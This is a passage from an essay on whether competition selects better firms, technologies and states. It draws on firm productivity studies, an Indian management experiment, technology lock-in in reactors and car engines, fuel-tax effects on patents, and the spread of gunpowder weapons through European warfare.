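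Nearly all of the change came from inside firms. In the median industry, shifts between firms contributed 10 per cent of the total in France, 9 per cent in the United States and 6 per cent in Britain. In Germany the figure was −1 per cent, meaning that employment had moved slightly towards less productive firms. There was little sign that selection was stronger in Britain and the United States, which regulate business less. The industries that stood out also differed from country to country. In textiles, shifts between firms supplied 57 per cent of the change in France but made a negative contribution in the other three countries.

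Employment is an imperfect guide, because an efficient firm may win customers without hiring anyone. Dosi and colleagues therefore also tested how well a firm's productivity relative to its industry explained its sales growth. In the median industry, relative productivity explained 19 per cent of the variation in sales growth in France, 18 per cent in Germany, 15 per cent in the United States and 14 per cent in Britain. Almost all of this came from changes in productivity. Firms that had just become more productive tended to grow, but a long-standing lead over rivals barely increased a firm's growth.

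That is awkward for the selection argument, in which better firms should keep growing faster than worse ones for as long as they remain better. Even the link with changes in productivity may not be due to selection. When a factory receives a large order, its sales rise, and so does its output per worker, because the same staff are busier. In the data, this looks the same as a firm improving its methods and winning customers as a result. Dosi and colleagues accepted that leaving out other causes of growth would probably make the link look stronger than it was. If so, the true effect of productivity is even weaker than they estimated.

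They suggested that a lasting lead has so little effect because official industry categories are too broad. Fiat, Audi and Ferrari all make cars, but few people choose between a small Fiat and a Ferrari, so it hardly matters which company has the higher output per worker. If Fiat becomes more efficient, it takes sales from other makers of small cars. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't have the data on individual products needed to test it.

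Another possibility is that efficient firms make more money but don't use it to expand. *Corporate performances and market selection* (2010), an earlier study of Italian and French firms, found that differences in efficiency led mainly to lasting differences in profit, and that growth was only weakly related to either. Friedman's argument requires profit to lead to growth. If these findings are typical, industries often don't meet that condition.

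The main gap in this evidence is firms that fail. Dosi and colleagues couldn't tell a firm that had closed from one whose records were missing, and they left out firms with fewer than 20 employees. About half of all new firms close within five years, so a lot of selection may happen among firms too young or too small to appear in the data. Some studies that do count openings and closures found that they added a small amount to an industry's productivity in the United States and Israel, while another found that they added more in Canada.

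There is some evidence that small firms face stronger selection. Dosi and colleagues compared firms with fewer than 250 employees to larger firms, in industries where both groups had contributed to productivity growth. Shifts between firms accounted for a larger share of the small firms' contribution than of the large firms' in 18 of 20 British industries and 10 of 11 American ones, but in only slightly more than half of the industries in France and Germany.

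### An experiment in Indian weaving mills

Factories can differ in productivity without any of them making a mistake. Where wages are low, for instance, repairing faulty cloth may be cheaper than preventing the faults. For *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013) changed how some badly run factories worked to test whether their existing practices were losing them money.

The researchers studied 28 plants belonging to 17 family-owned firms that wove cotton cloth around two textile towns in western India. The firms were large by Indian standards and averaged about 270 employees. An international consultancy had offered free help to 66 firms, and most declined, often because they didn't think they needed it or because it would take too much of their senior managers' time. The 17 that accepted were similar to the others in size and management quality.

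Consultants spent a month assessing each plant in the experiment against 38 standard practices, such as servicing machines regularly, recording why they broke down and keeping the factory floor tidy. The control plants received only this assessment. In the treatment plants, chosen at random, the consultants stayed another four months to help managers adopt the practices.

Productivity in the treated plants rose by 17 per cent in the first year. They produced better cloth, wasted less and held smaller stocks. An earlier version of the paper, *Does Management Matter?* (2011), put the gain at 11 per cent, and the exact figure is uncertain because there were so few plants. Innovation Growth Lab, which keeps a database of such trials, puts the increase in annual profit at about $325,000. The consultants estimated that the same help would have cost the firms about $250,000, so on these figures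 the extra profit would have covered the cost within a year. Within three years the treated firms had also opened more plants, as one would expect if better management leads to growth.

The owners had a clear incentive to adopt the practices much earlier, but firms that did not measure defects or stoppages apparently doubted that doing so would raise profits. J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, reports this in its summary *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India*. It adds that many firms had never heard of less common practices, such as daily factory meetings, and that some owners saw no need for quality control because their cloth was as good as that of other local firms. Alchian's test of survival uses the same comparison, since it requires a firm only to hold its own against its actual competitors.

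Ignorance explains why these firms had not changed, but not how they had survived competition from better-run firms. Bloom and colleagues concluded that limits on managers' time had kept the better-run firms from expanding. All the directors belonged to the owning families, so a well-run firm might have too few relatives to supervise new plants even if it had enough customers to expand.

Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues returned to the firms nine years after the experiment (*Do Management Interventions Last?*, 2020). The treated plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, often because a manager had left or the directors were short of time, but they still used the practices much more than the control plants did. One of the researchers put the gap at 19.7 percentage points in a World Bank blog post. Many of the practices had spread to other plants in the same firms, but few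 had spread between firms.

Alchian expected firms to copy whatever their successful rivals seemed to have in common. Here, a profitable way of running a mill was in use nearby for nine years, and other firms mostly did not copy it. They may not have been able to see it, since a rival can inspect a competitor's cloth much more easily than its maintenance records. Control plants with worse management were still operating, so selection hadn't removed the difference either.

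### Longer periods and stronger rivals

Selection may look weak because these studies cover too few years, or markets with too little competition. Dosi and colleagues partly tested the first possibility by averaging each firm's results over three or four years. Productivity then explained about 10 per cent of the variation in growth in France and Britain and 15 per cent in Germany and the United States, so using longer periods did not reveal stronger selection. But their data cover at most eight years, and selection could still matter a great deal over several decades.

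Opening a country to trade should have a faster effect. In the models that most trade economists now use, foreign competition forces the least productive plants to close and more productive ones take over their business, which raises an industry's average productivity even if no plant improves. According to Syverson's survey, studies by Nina Pavcnik, by Bernard, Jensen and Schott, and by others have confirmed many of the predicted patterns.

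In a 2003 paper, Syverson measured the effect of competition by comparing US industries in which customers can easily switch suppliers with those in which they can't, using records of about 200,000 plants. Where switching was easier, plants differed less in productivity and the median plant was more productive. He had already found the same pattern in ready-mixed concrete, which is costly to transport. In areas with few concrete plants, productivity varied more and was lower on average.

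Greater competition therefore seems to leave fewer inefficient plants, but this may be partly because some plants improve. Syverson's model treats each plant's productivity as fixed, so competition can raise the average only by closing inefficient plants. A real manager who is losing customers may improve the plant instead, which would also narrow the productivity gap between plants and raise the median.

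Private firms replaced state enterprises as the main producers in Chinese manufacturing between 1998 and 2005. Hsieh and Klenow estimate that better allocation of capital and labour among plants raised productivity by about 2 per cent a year over the same period, perhaps a third of its total growth. This contribution is much larger than the one Dosi and colleagues found from shifts between firms in the typical French, German, British or American industry, though the two studies used different methods.

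State-owned plants in China had revenue productivity 41 per cent lower than private domestic ones, which is consistent with subsidies keeping them open. Selection may have become stronger when the government stopped protecting them, but ownership accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in revenue productivity among Chinese plants, so other changes must have mattered too. India's experience also gives reason to doubt that market reforms always strengthen selection. Many of its reforms began in the late 1980s, but Hsieh and Klenow found that the allocation of resources among Indian plants got worse between 1987 and 1994, reducing productivity by nearly 2 per cent a year.

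## How early leads and public rules shaped reactors and car engines

The value of many technologies depends on how many other people use them, whereas a well-run weaving mill works just as well if all its neighbours are badly run. Engineers learn from the engines already on the road, and a driver can find a mechanic more easily if most mechanics know that type of engine. Economists call this increasing returns, meaning that each adoption makes a technology more attractive to the next buyer. An early lead is therefore an advantage in itself, so competition may not pick the most effective technology even if every buyer chooses sensibly.

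### How a market can settle on the worse technology

The economist W. Brian Arthur set out the best-known model of this problem in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Two new technologies compete to replace an old one. Buyers have different tastes and arrive one at a time, in random order, as their old equipment wears out. Each buys whichever technology is worth more to them at the time and keeps it. Nobody owns either technology, so nobody can discount it to attract customers.

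Suppose the technologies are two car engines, A and B. Town drivers prefer A at first and country drivers prefer B, but both groups value an engine more as more people buy it.

| Buyer | Value of engine A | Value of engine B |
|---|---|---|
| Town driver | 10 + past buyers of A | 8 + 2 × past buyers of B |
| Country driver | 8 + past buyers of A | 10 + 2 × past buyers of B |

If the first three buyers are town drivers, they all choose A, which is worth 10, then 11, then 12 to them, while B stays at 8. The fourth buyer is a country driver, who would have chosen B at the start. But A is now worth 8 + 3 = 11 to this driver and B only 10, so this driver also chooses A. Every later buyer does the same, which adds to A's lead.

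But B improves twice as fast as A. After 100 sales of A, the next buyer gets a value of 110 or 108 from it, depending on where they live. If those 100 people had bought B instead, the next buyer would get 208 or 210 from B. Each driver still bought the better engine available to them at the time.

If two country drivers had come first, everyone would have ended up with B. When the two kinds of driver are equally common, arrive in random order and toss a coin if indifferent, the market settles on B three times in four and on A otherwise. B's greater potential makes it more likely to win, but not certain to.

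In Arthur's basic version, unlike this one, each buyer gains as much from another sale of A as from another sale of B. He treated A's lead over B as a random walk that goes up or down by one with each buyer. Eventually one technology is so far ahead that even buyers who naturally prefer the other choose the leader. The market then has lock-in, which means that a technology persists because people adopted it early, even if another would have served better. Arthur's earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), notes that if the two technologies improve at different rates, the market can easily settle on the worse one.

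This doesn't happen to every technology. Hydroelectric power gets more expensive as it spreads, because builders use the best dam sites first. Buyers then turn to other sources, and several technologies share the market. Arthur thought most ways of generating electricity eventually behaved like this.

Where returns do increase, the timing of public policy matters a great deal. In the example, a subsidy of just over 1 would have persuaded the fourth buyer to choose B. After 100 sales of A, even a country driver would need a subsidy of more than 98 to choose B.

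Alchian warned that markets can select only among the methods firms have tried. In Arthur's model, the better technology can lose even when it is on sale from the start.

### How light water reactors became the standard

Reactors differ mainly in what slows the neutrons and what carries the heat away. A light water reactor uses ordinary water for both. In the 1950s, Britain and France were developing reactors that used graphite to slow the neutrons and gas to carry the heat, while Canada favoured heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. Those designs could run on natural uranium, but light water reactors needed enriched uranium, which the United States already produced for its weapons.

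In the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*. The magazine credits the economist Robin Cowan with showing, in a 1990 history, that light-water reactors won largely for reasons outside the technology.

The first reason was that the US Navy needed a reactor that would fit inside a submarine. Hyman Rickover, the officer who ran the programme, chose pressurised water for the *Nautilus*, which first sailed under nuclear power in 1955. The reactor in a second submarine, the *Seawolf*, was cooled by liquid sodium, but it leaked and the Navy replaced it with a water-cooled one.

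The US government also wanted a civilian power station quickly, partly because it feared that the Soviet Union or Britain would gain prestige by building one first. In 1953 it cancelled a reactor meant for an aircraft carrier and turned the project into a power station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania. The station opened in 1957 with a light-water reactor, the design the project's engineers knew best.

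Westinghouse had built the light water reactor for the *Nautilus*, and General Electric developed another kind. Both companies then had a product to sell. A 1958 agreement between the United States and Euratom, the European atomic energy organisation, offered loans and fuel guarantees to European utilities that bought American designs. From 1963 the two companies sold American utilities complete plants at fixed prices. They lost heavily on these sales but gained orders and experience. France gave up its own gas-cooled design in favour of light water in 1969.

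Cowan later modelled another advantage of an early lead. Each new plant improves the design and also reduces buyers' doubts about it. A utility ordering a light water reactor could visit several that were already running, but it had to partly guess at the merits of a rarer design.

Public money supported all of this. The US Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017) estimates that the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency that ran the American programme, accounted for about 20 per cent of federal research spending just after the war and about 10 per cent by the early 1960s. On average, around 40 per cent of the commission's research budget went to power reactors.

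The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 also limited the industry's liability for accidents. The value of that protection is very uncertain, but the US Department of Energy estimates that, up to 2005, it was worth at least as much as the commission's total spending on civilian reactor research between 1954 and 1972. The act would have protected any type of reactor, so it helps explain why American utilities bought nuclear plants at all, but not why they chose this type.

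Like the three town drivers, the Navy came first. It wanted a compact reactor, but compactness matters far less in a power station on land. Military rivalry explains why the United States built reactors so early and in such a hurry, but no competition between power stations had shown that light water produced the cheapest electricity. Officials brought about these early events, which were also larger and more deliberate than the chance order of buyers in Arthur's model. Officials elsewhere decided differently, and Canada's publicly owned utilities kept ordering heavy water reactors, and the design survived there.

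It is much harder to say whether the world ended up with a worse reactor. Britain persisted with gas cooling, but its Dungeness B station, begun in 1965, didn't supply electricity until 1983. The delay may have been due to a poor design, or to the builders' lack of the experience that their American competitors had gained from dozens of earlier orders. Because builders got less practice with every other design, the record isn't enough to settle the question.

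### The objection that proven cases are rare

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis think Arthur's followers blur three claims. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, they accept that early choices often persist, but point out that this may do no harm. An early choice may also turn out badly for reasons nobody could have known at the time. The error was avoidable only if somebody knew, or could have found out, that another path was better, and there was a practical way to take it. They found no convincingly documented case in which market activity had sustained an avoidable error.

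Sony's Betamax, the early leader in video recorders, lost to VHS, a rival that customers preferred. This is the opposite of lock-in, though it was supposed to be an example of it because many people believed that Betamax was better and lost through bad luck. As Liebowitz and Margolis tell it, Betamax had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years, but VHS overtook it within months of arriving because its larger cassette held enough tape for a whole film. By the middle of 1979 VHS was outselling Betamax by more than two to one.

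They argue that such errors are rare because somebody can usually make money by preventing them. Suppose a company owned engine B. It could pay the first town driver just over 2 to buy one. The next town driver would then value both engines at 10, so a token discount would be enough, and after that every driver would choose B without any payment. The company could recover its money by charging later buyers more. A's owner could offer discounts too, but B's owner could afford larger ones because B will eventually be worth more to customers. This can't happen in Arthur's model because he assumes that nobody owns either technology.

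This is a good reason to doubt stories about consumer products. It is less convincing for reactors, because a company promoting another design would have had to foresee how much it would improve after dozens of plants, then finance years of losses against competitors with government support. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998), in *Path Dependence*, confine their negative verdict to private markets and say that less is known outside them. A navy, a federal agency and several state-owned utilities made many of the important decisions about reactors. Still, nobody has shown that officials in the 1950s knowingly passed over a better reactor, so this is not a proven case of avoidable error.

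The early history of the car raises the same difficulty. Arthur suggested that steam cars might have matched or beaten petrol cars if engineers had developed them as far. In his account, petrol gained its decisive edge between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better than the steam cars of the day and larger manufacturers such as Ransom Olds switched to petrol. Liebowitz and Margolis say nobody can refute a similar claim about electric cars, because it depends on what we would now know about batteries if car makers had spent a century improving them. They are right, but for the same reason nobody can show that petrol was the better technology.

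### What fuel prices did to car makers' research

*Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2016) uses car makers' patents to test whether an industry built around the petrol engine changes direction when the rewards change.

Directed technical change is the theory that firms decide what to invent, as well as how much, based on prices and market size. If petrol becomes more expensive, more drivers buy electric cars. Firms can then sell an improvement to electric cars to more customers, so research on electric cars becomes more profitable.

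By the same reasoning, a firm's past has a lasting influence. A company that already makes good petrol engines sells a lot of petrol cars, so it earns more from improving those engines further. But each extra improvement may add less to an engine that is already highly developed. In the theoretical model that Aghion and colleagues used, the first effect outweighs the second if buyers switch readily enough between types of car.

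They took their data from a worldwide database kept by the European Patent Office. Most patents are worth very little, so they counted only inventions patented in Europe, Japan and the United States. Between 1978 and 2005, they counted 6,419 "clean" patents, for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles, and 18,652 "dirty" ones, for internal combustion engines. These patents belonged to 2,427 companies and 996 individuals. The dirty group included fuel-saving devices such as electronic fuel injection, which the researchers also analysed separately as "grey" patents.

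An earlier study by David Popp, using American data for 1970 to 1994, linked energy prices to energy-saving inventions, but anything else that affected the whole economy in those years might have influenced both. Aghion and colleagues addressed this problem by calculating a separate fuel price for each company. General Motors sells disproportionately in the United States and Toyota in Japan, so a rise in American fuel tax matters more to General Motors. For each company, they averaged national fuel prices, including tax, and gave more weight to countries where it had filed more patents, which they took as a sign of where it sold its cars.

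Suppose one firm's average fuel price is weighted 80 per cent to country X and 20 per cent to country Y, and another firm's is weighted the other way round. If fuel costs the same in both countries and a new tax raises the price in X by 10 per cent, the first firm's average price rises by 8 per cent and the second's by 2 per cent. If the first firm then shifts its research towards electric cars more than the second does, a worldwide trend is unlikely to explain the difference.

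In simplified form, their equation for clean patents was:

expected clean patents = exp(β ln P + γ ln C + δ ln D + other factors)

P is the firm's fuel price in the previous year, and C and D are its accumulated stocks of clean and dirty patents. The coefficient β gives the percentage change in clean patents that goes with a 1 per cent rise in the fuel price, holding other factors constant. These include inventions by firms in the places where this firm's inventors work, effects shared by all firms in a given year, and each firm's lasting tendency to patent a lot or a little. The paper also estimates a matching equation for dirty patents.

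Firms facing higher fuel prices produced more clean inventions and fewer dirty ones. This effect held when the researchers used only fuel taxes, which governments control, instead of the full price. Firms that had already patented more clean technology also went on to patent more of it, and the same was true of dirty technology. Inventors tended to follow the firms around them, so a company with laboratories in a country where others were working on clean cars was more likely to do so itself.

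This is mostly evidence that firms adapted to incentives. The study followed changes in what firms patented, and the industry's research could shift without any petrol specialist going bankrupt. Competition for customers helped create the incentive, but a legislature could strengthen or weaken it by changing the tax.

The influence of a firm's past resembles Arthur's lock-in within a single company, but it is weaker because prices could still change the direction of research. Each year of research on petrol engines also adds to the stock of knowledge that makes petrol research attractive the next year, which makes delay expensive. In lecture slides on a related theoretical model, Aghion (2015) recommends combining a carbon tax with subsidies for clean research and warns that waiting can be very costly.

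Patent counts don't show what people drive. According to the paper, the fuel efficiency of passenger cars rose by 6.5 per cent between 1980 and 2004 while their horsepower rose by 80 per cent, so better engines mostly gave drivers more power. Cause might also run partly the other way, since a government may find it easier to tax fuel if its own car makers already have alternatives to sell. The one-year lag and the allowance for each firm's general tendency reduce that problem but don't remove it.

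### Acemoglu and Johnson on who chooses

If taxes can redirect research, it matters who has the power to set them. In *Power and Progress* (2023), Daron Acemoglu, who developed much of the modern theory of directed technical change, and Simon Johnson argue that technology has no fixed path. Its direction, they argue, reflects the interests and ideas of whoever has the power to choose it, and institutions limit who has that power.

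Their main concern is whether workers gain. According to the Independent Institute's review, they argue that new technology brings general prosperity only if it raises what an additional worker can produce and workers have enough bargaining power to claim a share. Some automation does little for either. A self-service till, for instance, replaces a cashier but may save the shop little, because customers do the same work more slowly. An employer could instead invest in tools that make staff more useful, but may have no reason to do so if staff have no say.

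The book's historical evidence starts in England, where working people's incomes stagnated for the first hundred years of industrialisation, according to a summary from MIT. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that organised labour and regulation gained strength from the late nineteenth century. According to a free-market review from the Cato Institute, they credit this shift of power with the fast and more widely shared growth after the Second World War. Post-war rebuilding and other factors may also have caused that growth, so the timing alone is modest evidence for their claim.

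They also stress the power to persuade. Ferdinand de Lesseps, the French diplomat behind the Suez Canal, convinced politicians and investors that his plans served the common good, and tens of thousands of labourers suffered as a result. *Economists Being Economists*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, criticises the book for repeating that none of this was inevitable. Calling the outcome a choice does little to explain why powerful people kept choosing as they did, or what would have made them choose otherwise.

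De Lesseps's later career also shows that persuasion can determine which method people try first but cannot make that method work. He talked investors into paying for a sea-level canal through Panama, like the one at Suez. The project failed because of disease and the terrain, his company collapsed in 1889, and the canal that opened in 1914 used locks.

### Whether rivals can undercut the rules

Someone who believes in strong selection could accept all of this and reply that such rules survive only where rivals can't undercut the manufacturers that follow them. If one country makes its manufacturers behave better at some cost, manufacturers elsewhere will take their customers, and the country will have to abandon either the rule or the industry.

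This reply is often right about rules for how firms make things. If a law adds £500 to the cost of building a car at home, foreign firms can undercut home producers by up to that amount in every market. Aghion notes in his slides that under free trade, polluting production may move to countries that don't tax it. American car workers won generous contracts in the decades after 1945, when Detroit had few foreign competitors, and made large concessions around 1980, when Japanese imports were taking its customers. A recession hit at the same time, but the episode broadly fits the reply.

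Fuel taxes, by contrast, depend on where a car is driven. A Toyota driven in France burns the same taxed petrol as a Renault, so Toyota gains no advantage by building it in a country with cheap fuel. It can gain one by building a more economical car, which the tax encourages. The patent study depends on this, since its fuel prices are based on where a company sells rather than where it has its headquarters.

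The study also contains evidence against the reply's general claim that competition wears down every costly rule. Fuel prices differed between countries mainly because taxes did, and the average car sold in Europe had four cylinders while the average American car had six. If the claim were right, taxes in the high-tax countries should have fallen towards those in the low-tax ones during decades of trade in cars. Domestic politics can still weaken a fuel tax, because hauliers and motorists pay it and can vote against it, but that pressure doesn't come from foreign competition.

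The US government's loans, research and fuel supplies helped light water reactor suppliers undercut designs that other governments were trying to protect. A state can keep up such a subsidy for as long as its taxpayers allow, since its own industry benefits and much of the harm falls on foreign rivals.

The reply therefore applies mainly to rules that burden home producers and spare their foreign competitors. An AI law could have this effect if it applies where a company trains a model, but it could cover foreign competitors too if it applies where a company sells access to one. Governments can impose rules on foreign producers only in markets they control. They don't control an enemy's weapons, which is why Dafoe expected the least room for choice in war.

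## War between European states and the spread of gunpowder technology

Gunpowder weapons came from China, but by 1800 western Europeans made and used them better than anyone else and had conquered about 35 per cent of the globe, according to *Prices, the military revolution, and western Europe's comparative advantage in violence* (Hoffman, 2011). European states had also fought one another almost continuously since the late Middle Ages. If selection among states decides which technologies spread, it should be easiest to see in these wars, because a defeated state could lose its land or cease to exist, and no higher authority could change the rules.

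### How war built states

The sociologist Charles Tilly summed up the best-known account of how European states formed in the phrase "War made the state, and the state made war". Medieval kings usually relied on vassals, who defended their own part of the realm and in return collected revenue from the people there. As armies grew and fortresses became more expensive, kings needed more money than this arrangement raised. They sent out their own officials to collect taxes and encouraged merchants and bankers who could lend to them. The tax offices outlasted the war they were set up for, so kings could fight the next one on a larger scale. Larger states then took land from smaller ones and had more people to tax.

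Tilly stresses in *Warmaking/Statemaking* that rulers did none of this to create national states, and seldom foresaw them. This resembles Alchian's market, which fills up with efficient firms that nobody designed. But Alchian's argument holds even if firms act at random, whereas Tilly's kings were trying to win wars.

Kenneth Waltz, a theorist of international relations, generalised the argument in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He borrowed from the economics of markets, treating states like firms. Because no government stands above them, states must protect themselves. Competition makes them more alike because it may eliminate states that do badly and leads the others to imitate states that do well.

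Poland is an example of a state eliminated by its neighbours. Its nobles kept taxes low and the army small, and a single member of parliament could block legislation. Russia, Prussia and Austria each took some of its territory in 1772. Polish reformers adopted a stronger constitution in 1791, but Russia invaded the following year, and by 1795 the three neighbours had divided the rest.

Prussia's victories over Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71 led France and other powers to introduce their own versions of Prussian conscription and the Prussian general staff, a permanent body of officers who planned campaigns in peacetime. France lost some territory in the war, but the French state survived and changed its army.

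Selection occurs when states are eliminated. A state that imitates a rival is adapting instead, and the adaptation is anticipatory if the state copies the rival before losing anything. Waltz expected elimination to be rare, and said he would bet on states, perhaps even Uganda, to outlast companies such as Ford and IBM.

### Hoffman's tournament

Many historians have credited Europe's lead in gunpowder weapons to its constant rivalries. Philip Hoffman, an economic historian at the California Institute of Technology, thinks that rivalry alone can't explain it. French farmers sold their crops in highly competitive markets, yet their productivity hardly grew. South-east Asian states in the eighteenth century and Latin American states in the nineteenth were military rivals, but they didn't keep developing better weapons.

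Hoffman argues that European war was a tournament, in which the winner took a prize and the losers got nothing. Kings and princes competed for glory as well as land and revenue. They had learned from childhood to seek glory in war, and those who ruled the major states risked little personally if they lost.

He set this out as a mathematical model in *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?*, published in 2012. Two rulers each decide whether to prepare for war. Preparing has a fixed cost, b, which covers things like a tax administration and a basic army. A ruler who enters then decides how many units of resources, z, to put into the fight. Each unit has a political cost, c, because taxation provokes resistance. The prize is worth P, and a ruler's chance of winning equals his share of the total resources. Ruler 1 therefore expects to gain:

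P × z₁/(z₁ + z₂) − c₁z₁ − b

If each ruler responds as well as possible to the other, they spend P/(c₁ + c₂) units between them.

Suppose the prize is worth 100 and the fixed cost is 10. If a unit costs each ruler 1, each spends 25 units and has an even chance of winning, so each expects to gain 50 − 25 − 10 = 15. Both go to war, and together they spend 50 units. If taxes are harder to raise and a unit costs each ruler 4, they still fight and each expects to gain 15, but together they spend only 12.5 units. If a unit costs one ruler 1 and the other 3, the second would have only a one in four chance of winning and would expect to lose 3.75, so the second ruler stays out and there is no war.

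In the model, military spending improves technology through learning by doing. The more rulers spend on fighting, the more chances their gunmakers and officers have to find improvements. If each unit of spending had a 2 per cent chance of producing an improvement, 50 units would give a 64 per cent chance of at least one, while 12.5 units would give only a 22 per cent chance. After the war the loser copies the winner, so both sides start the next war with better weapons.

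Rivalry therefore improves gunpowder weapons quickly only if wars are frequent, rulers spend heavily on them, they buy guns instead of older weapons, and they can copy one another easily. Hoffman argues that at least one of these conditions was missing elsewhere. Indian rulers in the eighteenth century fought often, but raising taxes and centralising their finances was too difficult politically. China's main enemies were nomads from the north, and guns were of little use against them until the nineteenth century. Strong Chinese dynasties and the Tokugawa shoguns of Japan also defeated their rivals at home, which ended the contest there.

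This makes competition less decisive than it is in Dafoe's theory. Rival states in eighteenth-century India were in contact, and better guns would have helped any of them, but the technology still didn't advance quickly. The pace also depended on how much political institutions let rulers tax and on what rulers wanted. If the kings in the first example had cared less about glory, so that the prize was worth 50 to them instead of 100, they would have spent half as much. If it had been worth less than 40, they would not both have gone to war.

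### What happened to the price of guns

Hoffman used prices to check whether Europe's arms makers kept improving. Most were small workshops, and new ones could open fairly freely, so the price of a gun should have stayed close to what it cost to make. If wages and material prices double but the price of a cannon rises by only half, gunmakers must be using a quarter less labour and material per cannon.

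He measured this growth in productivity by comparing the price of weapons with the cost of labour, metal, wood and capital. He also compared weapon prices with those of ordinary goods that craftsmen made in a roughly similar way, namely spades in England and nails in France.

| Weapon | Period | Growth per year, using input costs | Growth per year, using spades or nails |
|---|---|---|---|
| French artillery | 1463–1785 | 0.6% | 0.7% |
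| French muskets | 1475–1792 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| French gunpowder | 1359–1765 | – | 0.3% |
| English artillery | 1382–1439 | 1.4% | 2.4% |
| English muskets | 1620–1678 | 0.6% | 1.6% |
| English pistols | 1556–1706 | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| English gunpowder | 1515–1791 | – | 0.8% |

In most of the pre-industrial economy, productivity grew by 0.1 per cent a year or less. At 0.6 per cent a year, a given weight of French cannon would have needed about a seventh as much labour and material in 1785 as in 1463. Part of the saving came from switching from bronze to cast iron in the seventeenth century. Cast iron cost a quarter to a third as much per kilogram, although iron guns had to be heavier.

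Hoffman found the fastest productivity growth in Frankfurt, where the prices of early handguns between 1399 and 1431 imply a rate of 3 per cent a year. At that rate, the cost of a gun relative to its inputs would have fallen by about 60 per cent over the period. Metalworkers were learning to use less copper, which was risky at a time when cannons often exploded and maimed their gunners.

These figures leave out most improvements in how well the guns worked. Hoffman calculates that the average French infantryman fired 0.2 successful shots a minute around 1600 and 2 a minute by 1750. The flintlock, which replaced a smouldering cord with a spark from a flint, accounted for only about 13 per cent of the improvement. Ramrods and paper cartridges made loading faster. The bayonet let a musketeer do a pikeman's job, so armies could give every infantryman a gun.

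Some of the samples are very small. The spade comparison for English muskets uses only seven prices, and the 0.1 per cent figure for French muskets is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Hoffman also found no long series of weapon prices from Asia. Estimates by a Chinese official in 1619 and 1630 imply that, relative to food, muskets cost three to nine times as much in China as in France or England, but Hoffman considers this evidence too thin for firm conclusions. Trade is better evidence that Europe had moved ahead. Rulers from the Middle East to East Asia hired European gunfounders and officers, and Hoffman finds that expertise in gunpowder weapons did not flow the other way.

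Military competition probably left most Europeans worse off. Even in 1752, a year of peace, France spent between 3 and 7 per cent of its national income on its armed forces. Hoffman judges that the damage from war outweighed the gains in making weapons. This fits Dafoe's point that competition can spread a technology without benefiting the people who live with it.

### Small states that survived

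Tilly estimated that the number of European states fell from about 200 in 1500 to as few as 25 in 1918, as we would expect if war removed states that fell behind. But Scott Abramson's *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State* (2016), which maps European states between 1100 and 1790, shows small states thriving long after large ones had supposedly taken over. The typical state became smaller, and large states were more likely to disappear than small ones. Abramson thinks fertile soil and growing towns explain the size of states better than war does.

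Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues (2023), in *War Did Make States*, combined Abramson's maps with a list of 346 wars between states. The number of states on the maps fell only from 263 in 1490 to 215 in 1790. But a count gives a tiny principality as much weight as Russia, so they also calculated the probability that two points chosen at random in Europe belonged to the same state. This equals the sum of the squares of each state's share of the land. Ten equal states would give 0.1, while one state with half the land and fifty equal states sharing the rest would give 0.255. Europe's figure rose from 0.09 in 1490 to 0.23 in 1790.

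Much of this growth came through war. Prussia made most of its gains that way, though France gained slightly more land peacefully. States that had gained land in earlier wars tended to gain more in later ones. Small states were more likely than large ones to disappear in wartime, but less likely to in peacetime. Many of the states that disappeared for reasons other than war did so through dynastic unions, in which one ruler's family acquired another's lands.

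This is good evidence of selection through growth but weaker evidence of selection through elimination. Cederman and colleagues found little support for a "Darwinian" process that works only through conquest. Their data cover territory but not armaments, so they can't show that states grew because they had better guns.

Small states survived better as a group than individually. Works in Progress' *The entrepreneurial state*, which uses maps of who actually controlled each piece of land, reports that the average European state with at least one city lasted less than a century. Selection therefore had a good deal of turnover to act on, but new small states must have kept forming, since so many were left in 1790.

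### Why the sovereign state replaced its rivals

Hendrik Spruyt, a political scientist, accepts that war mattered but thinks Tilly overstated its importance. In *The Sovereign State and Its Competitors* (1994), he compares France with the Italian city-states and the Hanseatic League, an association of mostly German trading towns. All three developed as trade revived in the Middle Ages. The league had no king and no fixed borders, but it won a war against Denmark that ended in 1370.

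Spruyt argues that sovereign states eventually did better because of their institutions. A king could impose common coinage, weights and laws throughout his territory, which made trade easier. The league found it hard to stop member towns from enjoying its privileges while ignoring its agreements. Other rulers preferred to deal with governments that could make their own people keep a treaty. Towns and princes could see these advantages, and some left the league or copied the sovereign state.

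This is still partly selection, because the league lost members while sovereign states grew. But the outcome depended on whom rulers and merchants were willing to deal with, as well as on who won battles. Rulers and merchants could have set different terms for those dealings, but they could not have changed the range of a cannon.

Rulers may also have protected one another from competition. *Economic Foundations of the Territorial State System* (Acharya and Lee, 2018) presents a theoretical model that treats Europe's system of borders as a cartel. Two neighbouring rulers competing for the same subjects must offer them low taxes or good government. If the rulers agree on a border and keep to their own side, both can charge higher taxes. The model shows that such an agreement could benefit both rulers, but not that it was the main reason for Europe's borders. If it was, many states survived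 because their rivals had agreed not to compete.

### Whether rulers could learn from war

J. C. Sharman, a scholar of international relations at Cambridge, doubts both of Waltz's mechanisms. In *Empires of the Weak* (2019), he argues that Europeans had no general military advantage over the larger Asian and African powers until the late eighteenth century. The Mughal Empire defeated the English East India Company in a war from 1686 to 1690, and Omani forces captured the main Portuguese fortress at Mombasa in 1698. In Asia, Europeans mostly controlled ports and sea routes, often with the permission of stronger rulers on land.

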